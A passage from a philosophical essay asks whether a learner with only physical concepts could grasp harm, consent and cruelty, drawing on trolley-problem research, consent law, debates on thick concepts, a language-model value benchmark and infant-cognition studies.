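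The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem, a thought experiment, in 1967. Two versions of it illustrate the rules. In both, a runaway train is about to kill five people. In the bystander case, someone can throw a switch to divert the train onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the footbridge case, someone can stop the train only by throwing a man off a bridge into its path. *Machine Learning and Human Cognition* (2017), a set of slides on Mikhail's theory, analyses the two plans as follows:

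| | Bystander | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Means | throwing the switch; turning the train | touching the man (battery); throwing him (battery); causing the train to hit him (battery) |
| End | preventing five deaths | preventing five deaths |
| Side effects | causing the train to hit the man (battery); his death (homicide) | his death (homicide) |

The man's death is a side effect in both cases. The footbridge plan needs only his body to stop the train, and would work just as well if he survived. The cases differ because the battery against him is a means on the footbridge but a side effect at the switch. According to the principle of double effect, it can be permissible to cause harm as a side effect of achieving a greater good, but not as a means to it. Together with a ban on purposeful battery, this principle permits flipping the switch but forbids throwing the man off the footbridge.

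The footbridge story does not mention whether the man agreed. On Mikhail's theory, readers assume that he wants to live and so would not consent.

### What people answer

Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke (1998), in *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, reported three experiments with a total of 125 men and women aged 18 to 60. Forty participants took part in the comparison of these two cases. Throwing the switch was judged permissible in about 95% of answers, and throwing the man in about 10% (χ² = 29.0, p < 0.001).

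Men and women gave similar judgements, but their reasons varied widely, and they consistently failed to state a principle that fitted their own answers. One wrote, "My reaction is intuitive and I realize not logically justifiable." Mikhail and colleagues compare this to grammar. English speakers notice that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule it breaks, and people may likewise apply moral rules they can't put into words.

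The basic result is well supported. *Moral Judgment and Deontology* (May 2014), a review of this research, cites a study of thousands of people in which 85% judged it permissible to throw the switch and 12% judged it permissible to throw the man. One study found the same contrast in children as young as three.

But the two cases differ in many ways besides the role of battery, so comparing them does not show which difference people respond to. A closer comparison uses two versions of a case in which a side track loops back to the main one. In the first, only a large man on the loop can stop the diverted train before it reaches the five. In the second, the man stands in front of a heavy object that would stop the train anyway. The switch, the train and the death are the same in both, but the man's body is a means of stopping the train only in the first.

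In the large study, 56% said it was permissible to turn the train when the man was a means, and 72% when he was not. Mikhail's own figures were 48% and 62%. Both differences are in the predicted direction but small compared with the 73-percentage-point gap between the original cases. Greene and colleagues used closely matched versions and found no significant difference. Other researchers suspect that Mikhail's wording caused the difference he found, because he called the man a "heavy object" in only one of the two stories. May replies that some of these later studies might have been too small to detect an effect, and that experiments with other stories find that people judge harm as a means more severely.

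A ban on purposeful battery can't fully explain people's judgments, since over half of people permitted it on the loop and only 12% on the footbridge. The footbridge plan contains three purposeful batteries and the loop plan only one, but if that explains the difference, the theory needs a rule for adding batteries together.

Mikhail's draft has better support from cases that don't involve trains. The philosophers Boorse and Sorensen asked students about two stories. In one, a woman sees a gunman aiming at her and can either leap aside, so that the bullet kills the woman behind her, or pull that woman in front of her as a shield. In the other, a camper escapes a bear either by outrunning a companion or by knocking the companion down for the bear to eat. Across both stories, 84% of students condemned using the other person but accepted leaping aside or outrunning the companion. The victim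 dies either way, but only the woman used as a shield and the companion who is knocked down suffer a purposeful battery.

### Is there a moral grammar?

Cushman and Young (2011) suggest that many of these patterns come from the ordinary psychology of causes and intentions rather than from specifically moral rules. People see someone who acts as causing an outcome more than someone who lets it happen, and they see harm used as a means as more intentional than harm as a side effect. Moral judgement then draws on these distinctions. If so, a learner that could represent causes and goals would already have much of the structure in the trolley table, though it would still have to be told that deaths are bad.

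In *The Rise of Moral Cognition*, Greene doubts that moral thinking involves distinctive processes. Greene compares morality to vehicles, which share a function but not a mechanism. A motorcycle has more in common with a lawnmower than with a sailboat. In earlier brain-imaging research, Greene and colleagues found that "personal" dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, produced more activity in regions associated with emotion than "impersonal" ones did. They concluded that emotion drives the judgements.

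Mikhail (2011), in *Emotion, Neuroscience, and Law*, replies that all but one of the personal dilemmas describe violent crimes or civil wrongs. *Any Animal Whatever* counts 22 of the 25 as batteries or homicides and two more as involving rape, while only five of the 19 impersonal dilemmas involve battery. The others include insider trading, tax evasion and vaccination policy. People may therefore feel upset because they have recognised a battery. The difference between the two sets of dilemmas is a flaw in the comparison, but it doesn't show that recognition comes before emotion.

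Martin (2012) raises a different problem in *Against the Linguistic Analogy*. People's judgements in such dilemmas vary with gender and favour the young, relatives and members of their own group. Martin concludes that either the theory lists the wrong rules or grammar is the wrong model. A defender could treat this partiality as interference, as linguists treat slips of the tongue, but would then need a way to identify interference other than its failure to fit the theory.

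There is also little evidence that moral codes vary as grammars supposedly do, with fixed principles and a few settings that differ between cultures. *Moral Nativism* (2017) reaches this conclusion, but it also argues that children learn moral rules so easily that the brain must be somehow prepared for them. The philosopher Aaron Zimmerman, one of the commentators on Mikhail's book *Elements of Moral Cognition*, also failed to find a difference between the loop cases. Mikhail's reply to these commentators (2013, in *Symposium on "Elements of Moral Cognition" in Jerusalem Review of Legal Studies*) discusses, among other things, whether the trolley data can be replicated and whether double effect accurately describes people's judgements.

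Whether humans are born with the conversion rules matters less here than what the rules contain, because a programmer could write them into a machine either way. Besides specifying that death is bad, the programmer would have to supply a way to tell whether someone has consented.

### Express, implied and hypothetical consent

Consent can be express, as when a patient signs a form. What it covers matters as much as whether it was given. In *Mohr v. Williams* (Minnesota, 1905), a patient agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon found that her left ear was worse and operated on that one instead. The court treated this as a battery, although he operated skilfully. Mikhail adds that a nurse's movements can be a routine examination or sexual battery, depending on the nurse's state of mind and exactly what the patient agreed to.

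Implied consent depends on what a reasonable person would infer from someone's behaviour. In *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.* (1891), a passenger joined a line of people waiting for vaccination and held up her arm to the ship's doctor. She later sued, but the court held that the doctor was entitled to rely on her behaviour, whatever she privately felt.

Hypothetical consent requires no agreement from the actual person. Doctors may operate on an unconscious accident victim because a reasonable person in that position would have agreed. Mikhail tested a similar case by reversing the footbridge story, so that someone throws a man out of the train's path and injures him to save his life. The vast majority of participants judged this permissible, although the question described the act as throwing the man, just as in the original story.

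It is doubtful whether hypothetical consent is consent. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin similarly argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. Perhaps emergency treatment is instead permissible because it serves the patient's interests and nobody can ask the patient. But the patient's wishes can override those interests. In the Canadian case *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), a doctor gave an unconscious woman a blood transfusion that may have saved her life. She was a Jehovah's Witness and carried a card refusing blood, which the doctor had seen. The court held that the transfusion was a battery, though it would have been lawful without the card.

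### A state of mind or a communication?

Philosophers disagree about what consent is. Heidi Hurd and Larry Alexander argue that it is a state of mind. For Hurd, it is an intention that the other person do the act, while for Alexander it is closer to privately waiving one's objection. Others, including Tom Dougherty, hold that consent requires communication.

The case for treating consent as a state of mind is that consent matters because it lets people control what happens to their own bodies. Suppose a woman wants her partner to wake her with a kiss but falls asleep before telling him. If he kisses her, he may have presumed too much, but he doesn't seem to have overridden her will. Words also seem insufficient without the right state of mind, since a tourist who says yes to a question in a language she doesn't understand has not agreed to anything.

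Defenders of communication answer that consent changes what other people are allowed to do, much as a promise changes what someone is obliged to do, and a promise must be communicated to be binding. People also need a public way to grant and withdraw permission, so that others can know what they are allowed to do and be held responsible for what they do. On this view, the sleeping woman's partner has good reason to expect her forgiveness, given her wish, but he does not have her permission.

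Hurd and Alexander can also explain the court's decision in *O'Brien*, though it may seem to favor the communication view. They can accept that the passenger did not consent and add that the doctor was not to blame for a reasonable mistake. Many philosophers combine the views and require both a willing state of mind and some outward sign of it.

Whether consent is a state of mind or a communication affects what a learner has to detect. If it is a state of mind, the relevant facts are in one person's brain, and the learner needs to know which brain states count as willingness. If it is a communication, the learner can observe the signal but must know what it means. A person can raise an arm to offer it for an injection, hail a taxi or ward off a blow.

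### Competence, information and freedom from coercion

Consent sometimes requires more than a clear yes. The Belmont Report, an influential 1979 statement of research ethics by a US government commission, requires that people receive adequate information, understand it and agree voluntarily. Doctors and courts also ask whether a patient is competent to decide. Under the UK's Mental Capacity Act of 2005, that means being able to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate the decision.

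Much of this is psychological, and a learner with a good model of minds could test for it. But deciding how much understanding is enough is partly a value judgment. A low standard lets confused people agree to things that will hurt them, while a high one takes decisions away from people who could make them. Consent also depends on what the person has been told. A patient who lets an impostor examine her because he claims to be a doctor has not validly consented. If a real doctor lies about having enjoyed his holiday, her consent is still valid. Between these extremes, someone has to make a value judgment about which facts matter.

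Coercion raises the same problem as the default in definitions of harm. Suppose a boatman will pull a drowning swimmer out of the water only for a thousand pounds. This is a harsh offer if he is a passing stranger, but extortion if he is the lifeguard on duty, because the swimmer was already entitled to a rescue. The words, the boat and the swimmer's fear can be identical in both cases. Robert Nozick suggested that whether a proposal is a threat depends on whether it would leave someone worse off than in the normal or morally expected course of events, and what is morally expected is a normative question.

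This may make the definition of battery circular. Battery requires a lack of consent, valid consent requires freedom from coercion, and coercion depends on what people are entitled to, which includes not suffering battery. A designer could avoid the circle in the clearest cases by listing certain threats, such as threats to injure or imprison someone, and treating any agreement obtained by them as invalid. The list would cover most armed robberies but not the lifeguard's case.

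### What a physical description would have to include

The fact that settles whether someone consented can be outside a camera's view, like the signal agreed in advance in the doorway scene. In the Malette case, that fact was just a card in the patient's purse. A camera pointed at the transfusion would have recorded the same needle and the same blood with or without the card, even at the level of molecules.

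A wider description would have to go back far enough to include any consent the patient had given, refused or withdrawn. It would have to include both people's brains, since the nurse's purpose matters as well as the patient's understanding. It would also have to cover the people whose usage gives words and gestures their meaning, and the institutions that decide who counts as a doctor or an adult. To rule out coercion, the learner would have to work out what would have happened if the patient had refused. It could do this with a structural causal model if the model included the people who would have carried out any threat.

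All this very plausibly determines whether a person consented, but the learner would still lack an explicit definition of consent, because it could not tell which of the billions of details in the description matter.

A designer might settle for a crude rule, such as touching people only if they have just said yes and stopping as soon as they object. The learner's mistakes would then mostly be failures to act, which are often easier to put right than an assault. But it would leave an unconscious accident victim untreated, and it would accept a yes from someone too frightened to refuse.

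### Facts that depend on acceptance

In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the philosopher John Searle gives a general account of how physical things acquire a social status. A coin's mass doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, but the coin is money only because people collectively accept it as money. Searle's formula for facts of the second kind is "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a piece of printed paper counts as a ten-dollar bill in the United States, so people can buy things with it, which its physical properties alone would not allow.

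Applied to consent, the formula would be that in a hospital, a signature on a form counts as permission to operate, but not when an actor signs the same form in a play. People usually accept the general rule rather than each instance of it, so a banknote that falls behind a cupboard at the mint is still money even if no one ever thinks about it, and a signature can count as consent before anybody has read it.

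Defining money as whatever people accept as money seems circular. Searle replies that the word "money" stands for practices such as buying, selling and paying debts, which one could describe without using the word. The physical learner might approach consent the same way, by watching how people respond to touching and noticing that after certain signals they do not protest, call the police or demand compensation. In time it could predict quite well what a community treats as consent.

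But a community can be wrong about consent, whereas it can hardly be wrong about what counts as its own money. English law long treated marriage as a wife's standing consent to sex, and the courts fully abandoned this doctrine only in 1991. A learner that had studied earlier court records would have concluded that a husband could not rape his wife. Searle's account therefore suits legal consent much better than moral consent. On Hurd's view, moral consent is not a social fact, because a person can be willing or unwilling whatever anyone else accepts. Social acceptance still affects how people can express their willingness.

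### When children understand permission

Children grasp some of this early. Harris and Núñez (1996) told three- and four-year-olds about rules, such as that a girl must wear an apron when she paints. Most could pick out the picture of the girl painting without an apron from others in which she painted with one or went without one while not painting. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) taught children a new game and then had a puppet play it wrongly. Three-year-olds often protested and corrected the puppet, while two-year-olds did so less clearly. The puppet's movements were harmless and broke only a rule that the experimenters had just made up, so the three-year-olds already treated some actions as wrong within a particular game.

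Van de Vondervoort and Friedman (2015) studied consent more directly by asking four-year-olds and adults about harmless actions that affected someone's body or belongings. Both age groups judged an action acceptable when the other person approved, but when that person disapproved, the judgements depended on whose body or object it was. Four-year-olds seem to understand that people have a special say over their own bodies, and that their approval can make a touch acceptable. May also cites evidence that children take intentions into account by age four and distinguish acts from omissions by five.

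The abilities needed for valid consent take longer to develop. Weithorn and Campbell (1982) gave people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21 a series of hypothetical medical decisions. The 14-year-olds reasoned about as well as the adults. The nine-year-olds understood less and reasoned less well, but they usually made sensible choices. Calm hypothetical questions probably overstate the competence of teenagers, who may do worse when they are frightened or a friend is urging them on.

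None of these studies shows that children build the concept of consent from physical concepts. By the age of four, a child has heard "ask first" and "stop, she doesn't like it" many times, and has both wanted a touch and wanted one to end.

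## Cruelty: whether a value concept follows any physical pattern

Every definition of harm or consent so far has relied on something outside physics, such as a measure of welfare or a view about what people are entitled to. Perhaps nobody has found the right physical definition yet, or perhaps none exists because cruel acts, for example, have nothing in common except that they are cruel.

### Describing and evaluating at once

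Cruelty is a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates. Calling an act cruel condemns it and implies that it involved suffering, whereas calling it bad reveals almost nothing about what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives kindness, courage, tact and selfishness as other examples, and contrasts them with thin concepts such as good, bad, right and wrong.

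Thick concepts look like the easiest value concepts to give to a learner with only physical concepts, because they contain so much description. A designer might try to split cruelty into a value-free description D and a verdict:

an act is cruel if and only if it fits D and is bad because it fits D.

The word "because" excludes acts that fit D but are bad for some unrelated reason. The philosopher R. M. Hare held a version of this view in which D alone picks out the cruel acts. On his view, anyone who judges one act bad because it fits D must, to be consistent, judge every other act that fits D bad too. If Hare is right, the learner could find all the cruel acts using only D, and people could supply the judgment that those acts are bad.

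### McDowell's outsider

In *Non-cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), the philosopher John McDowell doubts that there has to be any such description. He imagines a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who does not share its outlook. Applied to cruelty, the encyclopedia's reconstruction of the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If a value-free description fitted all and only cruel acts, an outsider could use it to predict which new acts the community would call cruel, without understanding what the community objects to in cruelty.
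2. No outsider could predict this without that understanding.
3. Therefore, no value-free description fits all and only cruel acts.

Philosophers call a concept shapeless if nothing value-free unites its instances. Cruelty could be shapeless and still supervene on the physical. Even if no two acts could differ in cruelty without differing physically, the cruel ones might not form a group that anyone could recognise in physical terms. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, notes that McDowell meant shapelessness to apply to all value concepts, including thin ones.

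The main support for the second premise comes from examples. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes three from the philosopher Margaret Little, who says it might be cruel to kick a dog, to tease someone who is easily hurt, or to forget to put a friend on the guest list for a party. A doctor who performs a spinal tap causes more pain than a missed invitation does, but is not cruel. The philosopher Simon Kirchin describes an adult who refuses to share chocolate with a child. Refusing might be cruel, but it could be kind if the adult is worried about the child's teeth. Sharing might be kinder if someone has just hurt the child's feelings, and there seems to be no end to the details that could be added.

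But the two premises are most plausible for different outsiders. The first requires an outsider who can find any pattern that exists, however complicated. The second is easy to believe of an anthropologist who has watched a few dozen incidents, but that anthropologist's failure might show only that the pattern is hard to find. Roberts makes a similar point about a theory by Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, on which the meaning of a thick word indicates only the general kind of feature that matters. On that theory, a value-free pattern could exist even though an outsider would be very unlikely to spot it. People might also have to discover the pattern by investigation, as chemists discovered that water is H₂O.

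McDowell argued that supervenience leaves open the possibility that value concepts are shapeless, and he tried to remove what he saw as a prejudice against that idea. He did not claim to have proved it. Roberts concludes that neither side has a decisive argument.

### The argument from learning

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, stress how closely moral judgements follow descriptive information. Suppose we learn that someone broke a promise, and judge that this was wrong. We then learn that breaking it saved a life, and we change our minds. If we later learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our first judgement.

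Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out Jackson and colleagues' argument that moral words follow a pattern. Moral words apply to acts because of what the acts are like, so people who accept abortion but oppose infanticide have to point to some difference between the two. People also learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. Jackson and colleagues argue that if the examples had nothing in common, it would be incredible that people apply the words so consistently. They conclude that there must be a pattern to learn, even if it is enormously complex.

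Examples alone do not determine which new acts count as cruel. Suppose ten yes-or-no features are enough to describe any act, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible kinds of act. A rule for cruelty could classify each kind either way, which gives 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. After a child has heard the correct verdict on 100 kinds, 2⁹²⁴ rules still fit those verdicts. For any other kind, exactly half of these remaining rules classify it as cruel. A child who reliably gets new cases right must therefore favour some rules over others.

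This supports Jackson and colleagues' claim that there is a pattern to learn. But it doesn't show that the pattern is simple in physical terms, because a rule may be easy to learn due to the learner's own bias toward some rules over others.

### A pattern for whom?

According to McDowell, people can learn moral words because they share interests, feelings and a sense of what matters. Similarly, friends often agree about which new jokes are funny, though nobody expects funny jokes to share a pattern of sounds. Tsu gives the example of an elderly man in colourful clothes who dances in front of his aged parents. People in China would recognise this as filial piety (devotion to one's parents), but a foreigner could watch several performances, notice what they had in common and still not know why the term applied.

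A pattern that exists only relative to human responses can still be physical, since those responses depend on human brains. A learner could, in principle, describe cruel acts as those that would produce a certain response in a certain kind of brain. However, this describes the people judging the act rather than the act itself. In practice, the learner would be predicting what people would say, so it would rely on people who already have the concept. It would also copy their mistakes. For example, a learner trained on old court records would have copied the courts' mistakes about consent in marriage. To avoid such mistakes, the designer would have to choose whose responses count and under what conditions, which is itself a value judgement.

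The pattern might instead exist in the acts but be too complex to state in physical terms. The philosopher Jay Garfield objects that a pattern must be short and clear for people to learn it, and Tsu adds that nobody has stated one. This failure is weak evidence, because people also recognise faces by patterns they can't state. Väyrynen points out that a pattern too complex for language or thought would still be a pattern, so the concept would not be shapeless. A designer could not define such a pattern by hand, but its complexity would not stop a machine with enough examples from learning it.

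People may not look for a common feature. In experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, people took longer to identify penguins as birds than to identify robins as birds, which suggests that they compare new cases with typical ones. Tsu uses this finding against Jackson and colleagues. But closeness to a typical example is also a pattern, and a machine could use it if it had a suitable measure of closeness. A learner with only physical concepts probably would not have one. In movement and force, kicking a dog is much more like kicking a football than like leaving someone off a guest list, which can also be cruel.

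Jackson and colleagues also allow the pattern to be a list of alternatives joined by "or". Tsu objects that some lists are too trivial to count, such as the one for jade, a word people use for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemistry. Yet "jadeite or nephrite" would be very useful to a physical learner because it is a complete definition. Cruelty is harder because nobody knows how to complete the list, and a list of past cases doesn't determine whether a new case is cruel.

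### What shapelessness would mean for a physical learner

Roberts works out what follows if thick concepts are shapeless and nobody can split them into a description and a thin verdict. A feature that makes one act tactful could make another tactless. Interrupting someone is usually rude, for example, but it can be tactful if it stops them from making an embarrassing mistake. People would have no useful general principle for deciding in advance which features matter, so they would have to judge each case separately.

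Two acts could also share all their own value-free features and still differ in tact because of their surroundings. Roberts argues that the acts are guaranteed the same verdict only if the entire worlds they take place in match. In practice, nothing on Neptune affects whether a remark in London is tactful, so a designer might want to give the learner a smaller description. But on this view, no value-free rule determines what can safely be left out.

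Väyrynen accepts that no value-free description seems to capture exactly what a value word applies to, but doubts that this has much to do with value. Nobody can say exactly which things are painful without using the concept of pain, yet Väyrynen does not count "painful" as an evaluative word. Some terms for biological structures may work the same way. Removing a gene can leave an animal's development unchanged because other genes do the same job, so a structure need not correspond to any fixed set of molecular events. "Horse" and "red" are also hard to define in other terms.

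This is partly encouraging for a designer, because machines learn to recognise horses without a definition. But it also suggests that a learner with only physical concepts may get stuck before it reaches any value concept. Cruelty usually involves pain or distress, and if the learner cannot work out from physics what those are, removing the evaluative part of "cruel" will not help much.

The philosophical dispute is about whether cruel acts share any feature that can be described without value terms, but this learner needs a feature that can be described in physical terms. If cruel acts share no value-free feature, they share no physical pattern either. But a shared value-free feature could be psychological, such as indifference to someone's distress, and a learner with only physical concepts might still be unable to identify it.

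### Moore's open question

G. E. Moore's open-question argument, from *Principia Ethica* (1903), is an older challenge to definitions of value. Suppose someone proposes that "good" means "pleasant". A person who understands both words can still sensibly ask whether something pleasant is good, but nobody who understands "bachelor" can sensibly ask whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore argued that the question stays open for every natural property, and concluded that "good" does not mean the same as any of them.

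Moore's argument concerns what a word means, while shapelessness concerns which things it applies to. Before modern chemistry, people could sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was. Väyrynen notes that Moore himself allowed that all good things might share some natural property. A learner that found this property could pick out the good things even if "good" meant something else. Moore's argument therefore does not show that there is no pattern to learn, and it is more useful as a warning to designers. If they define cruelty as activity in certain pain nerves, and people can still sensibly ask whether such activity is always cruel, the designers have made a claim about cruelty that needs evidence, not just explained the word.

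The question may be closed for some thick concepts. In 1958, Philippa Foot argued that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it is rude. Critics reply that the same reasoning would lead us from "this is an overt sexual display" to "this is lewd", and then to "this is bad in a way", though many people accept the first statement and reject the last. Even if Foot is right about rudeness, her description of it relies on the concepts of offence and respect, so it would not help a learner that has only physical concepts.

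### A test with language models

An experiment with language models gives an empirical parallel to the problem of learning from examples. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested whether models attribute a person's choices to a value or to a surface preference that happens to go with it. The models read descriptions of a user's choices between AI assistants. In the example below, the user always chooses option 1:

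| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | avoids harm, formal language | promotes justice, informal language |
| Test | avoids harm, informal language | promotes justice, formal language |

The examples fit both a user who cares about avoiding harm and one who just likes formal language. In the test, the first user would choose option 1 and the second would choose option 2, so the model's prediction shows which explanation it gives more weight to.

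The researchers combined 11 values with 20 surface preferences in areas such as healthcare and finance. They asked each of nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta, all released in 2024 or early 2025, 12,000 test questions. On average, the models predicted the choice that matched the value only 30% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Scores ranged from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones.

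More examples did not help. The average was 31% with five examples and 30% with 20 or 40, as one would expect if every new example fits both explanations. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25%. Telling them to generalise from the underlying value raised the average only to 33%.

These scores are not error rates, because the examples do not determine whether the user cares about harm or formality. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the choice that matches the value is not always reasonable. When people knew which value the user preferred, they predicted the matching choice in 91% of cases. This shows that the options expressed the intended values, but it does not show what people would infer from the examples alone.

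The experiment has little bearing on whether cruelty is shapeless. The models had learned from text full of value words, and the options almost named the values. One option described an assistant that prefers methods that "minimize potential negative impacts" on people. The models were choosing between two patterns they could already represent, while McDowell's outsider may have no value-free pattern to find.

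The results show how much a learner's own preferences among patterns can affect what it learns from examples. Better examples could remove the ambiguity here. If the user chose an informal assistant that avoids harm over a formal one that promotes justice, the models would have evidence that the user cares more about harm than about formality. But if McDowell is right about cruelty, better examples would not be enough for a learner limited to value-free patterns, because every such pattern that fitted the examples would eventually misclassify some new case.

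## Infants: which concepts humans start with

If infants start with only the concepts of bodies, motions and forces, then humans show that a learner with only physical concepts can come to understand cruelty, harm and consent. If infants start with more than that, humans are not an example of such a learner, and the extra concepts are candidates for what a designer would have to add.

In *Précis of What Babies Know*, the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke (2024) proposes that infants start with six specialised systems for representing the world, which she calls core knowledge.

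| System | What it represents | An early ability or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | solid bodies that persist and move continuously | four-month-olds can infer the hidden middle of a moving rod |
| Places | distances and directions in the surroundings | toddlers who have lost their bearings use the shape of a room but ignore a brightly coloured wall |
| Number | the rough size of a set | newborns can match 4 or 12 sounds to as many shapes, but fail with 4 and 8 |
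| Geometry | the forms of things, such as plants | researchers have studied this system least |
| Agents | beings that move themselves and act efficiently to reach goals | three-month-olds expect direct reaches |
| Social beings | beings that share experiences and form lasting bonds | four-month-olds look longer at a character that imitates others |

Spelke places these systems between perception and belief. They work automatically from birth, as perception does, but like beliefs they concern things nobody can see directly, such as the solidity of an object that no one has touched. She also thinks they stay the same throughout life and that many other animals share them.

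A learner with only physical concepts could have the systems for objects, places, number and geometry. It would lack the systems for agents and social beings, so the evidence for those two matters most here.

### What looking times can show

Infants cannot answer questions, so researchers measure how long they look at things. In a typical looking-time experiment, infants watch one event repeatedly until they lose interest and look away sooner. The experimenter then shows them two new events. If the infants look longer at one, they have presumably noticed a bigger change from what they saw before, or from what they expected.

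Kellman and Spelke (1983) used this method with four-month-olds, who watched a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. The experimenters then removed the block to reveal either one whole rod or two short rods with a gap between them. If the rod had been still, the infants looked equally long at both, so they apparently had no expectation about the hidden part. If the two visible ends had moved back and forth together, the infants took them to be parts of a single body.

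This knowledge of objects is real but limited. In an experiment by Xu and Carey (1996), a toy duck and a child's shoe appeared one at a time from opposite sides of a screen. When the screen came down, ten-month-olds were no more surprised to find one object than two. They had noticed that the duck and the shoe looked different, but they tracked objects by their paths rather than their appearance.

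The experiment on agents is more relevant to values. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) showed three-month-olds a person reaching over a barrier to touch an object, which lit up on contact. After the infants lost interest, the experimenters removed the barrier. The infants then looked longer when the hand took the same curved path, now a needless detour, than when it reached straight for the object. A learner that only recorded trajectories should have done the opposite, because the curved path was familiar and the straight one was new. The effect disappeared when the object lit up without contact, so the infants seem to have needed evidence that the reach caused something.

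Three-month-olds expect others to reach for things efficiently, which is close to the assumption behind inverse planning. They cannot yet reach for things themselves, so they did not learn this from their own reaching. By ten months, infants also use effort to judge preferences. If an agent has worked harder to reach one target than another, they expect it to choose that target when both are equally easy to reach.

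### Agents and social beings

Newborns tend to look back at a face that looks at them. By twelve months, infants use other people's behaviour to work out their own social connections. In one experiment, infants watched their parent imitate one of two puppets. When a voice then called the infant's name while both puppets moved their mouths, the infants looked at the puppet their parent had imitated. They did not do this when the imitator was another baby's parent.

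Spelke claims that the systems for agents and for social beings stay separate until infants are about ten months old. Before then, infants can see a movement as an action on an object or as a social gesture, but not as both. For example, when two people talk face to face and then swap places, ten-month-olds expect both to turn and face each other again, but younger infants aren't surprised if one turns away. Nine-month-olds smile at people who copy their aimless gestures, but not at people who copy what they do with objects. Younger infants also accept toys from anyone and show no understanding of gifts.

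Spelke suggests that the two systems compete for attention and that language helps join them. An infant who hears "Look, a duck" can take it as an invitation to share an experience of an object, which involves both systems at once. She describes this as a hypothesis and says the changes at ten months may have other causes.

The concept of helping requires both systems, because a helper's goal is for another agent to succeed. If Spelke is right, young infants cannot represent such a goal, so they cannot have the concept. The psychologist Kiley Hamlin has spent nearly two decades collecting evidence that young infants do have it.

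### The hill experiment and its critics

In 2007, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed infants aged six and ten months a wooden shape with eyes that tried to climb a steep hill and kept slipping back. On some trials a second character pushed the climber to the top, and on others a third character pushed it down. An experimenter then offered the infants the helper and the hinderer, and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Infants also preferred the helper to a neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer. The researchers concluded that infants evaluate others by how they treat third parties, before anyone could have taught them to.

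*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012) proposed a simpler explanation. In the original show, the climber bounced up and down when it reached the top. Infants may like bouncing and so reach for whichever character they associate with it. In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, Hamlin (2015) tested whether bouncing or the direction of the climber's gaze explained infants' preference. Infants preferred the character that pushed the climber up only if the climber had been looking towards the top, which made its goal clear.

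*Core morality?* (Hamlin, 2023) argues from a wider set of studies that infants understand social goals before ten months. Infants of six and ten months preferred a character that pushed a climber uphill to one that made the same movement separately. This is evidence against Spelke's suggestion that infants like helpers because they like imitators, and a helper moves the same way as the character it helps. In another study, eight-month-olds preferred a character that tried to help and failed to one that tried to hinder and failed. Brandon Woo and Spelke found that eight-month-olds preferred a character that wrongly believed it was helping to one that helped without knowing it.

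Spelke (2024), in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, answers that infants may choose helpers for reasons other than the helper's kindness. A helper completes an action that someone else keeps failing to complete, so infants may see it as more capable rather than kinder. The helper also makes something new happen, and infants may reach for it to learn about it. Spelke adds that the same push up a hill is kind if the pusher wants the climber to succeed, but not if the pusher just wants the climber out of the way. A system that builds on perception can't easily tell the two cases apart.

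This reply works well for the original experiment, but less well for the study of mistaken beliefs and the failed attempts to help, where the helper completed nothing. But nearly all of these findings depend on an infant's choice between two characters, a measure that has turned out to be less dependable than it seemed.

### Replications

Several laboratories failed to repeat the early results. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice to replicate a study that used a puppet show in which the protagonist tries to open a box. In the original study, 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper, but neither attempt reproduced this. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants reached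 for the helper.

The largest test came from ManyBabies, a consortium that runs the same infant experiment in many laboratories. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories on five continents and analysed the results of 567 of them, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. Hamlin was the senior author. In the social version, 49.34% of infants chose the helper. In a non-social version, where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%, and the two figures did not differ reliably from each other.

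If about half of the 567 infants saw the social version, the margin of error is roughly six percentage points, so the true share of infants who choose the helper in this procedure is probably between 43% and 55%, far below the 2007 figures. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference is weaker than previously estimated, absent, or later to develop.

The result does not show that the 2007 infants chose at random. The ManyBabies infants watched videos instead of live puppets, and the videos may have engaged them less. The analysis also left out nearly half of the infants tested. In remarks quoted in PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates*, Michael Frank, who founded ManyBabies, warned against jumping to the conclusion that the original finding was wrong. However, a preference that disappears when infants watch a video is not very robust, and the hill experiment is no longer good evidence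 that infants are born with moral judgement.

### Five-day-old newborns

Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, used a different measure and got a very different result. They tested babies about five days old in a hospital in Catania, Sicily. Each baby sat on a parent's lap in front of a screen that looped two short films side by side. The films showed only grey balls without faces, and the researchers measured how long the baby looked at each film over two one-minute trials.

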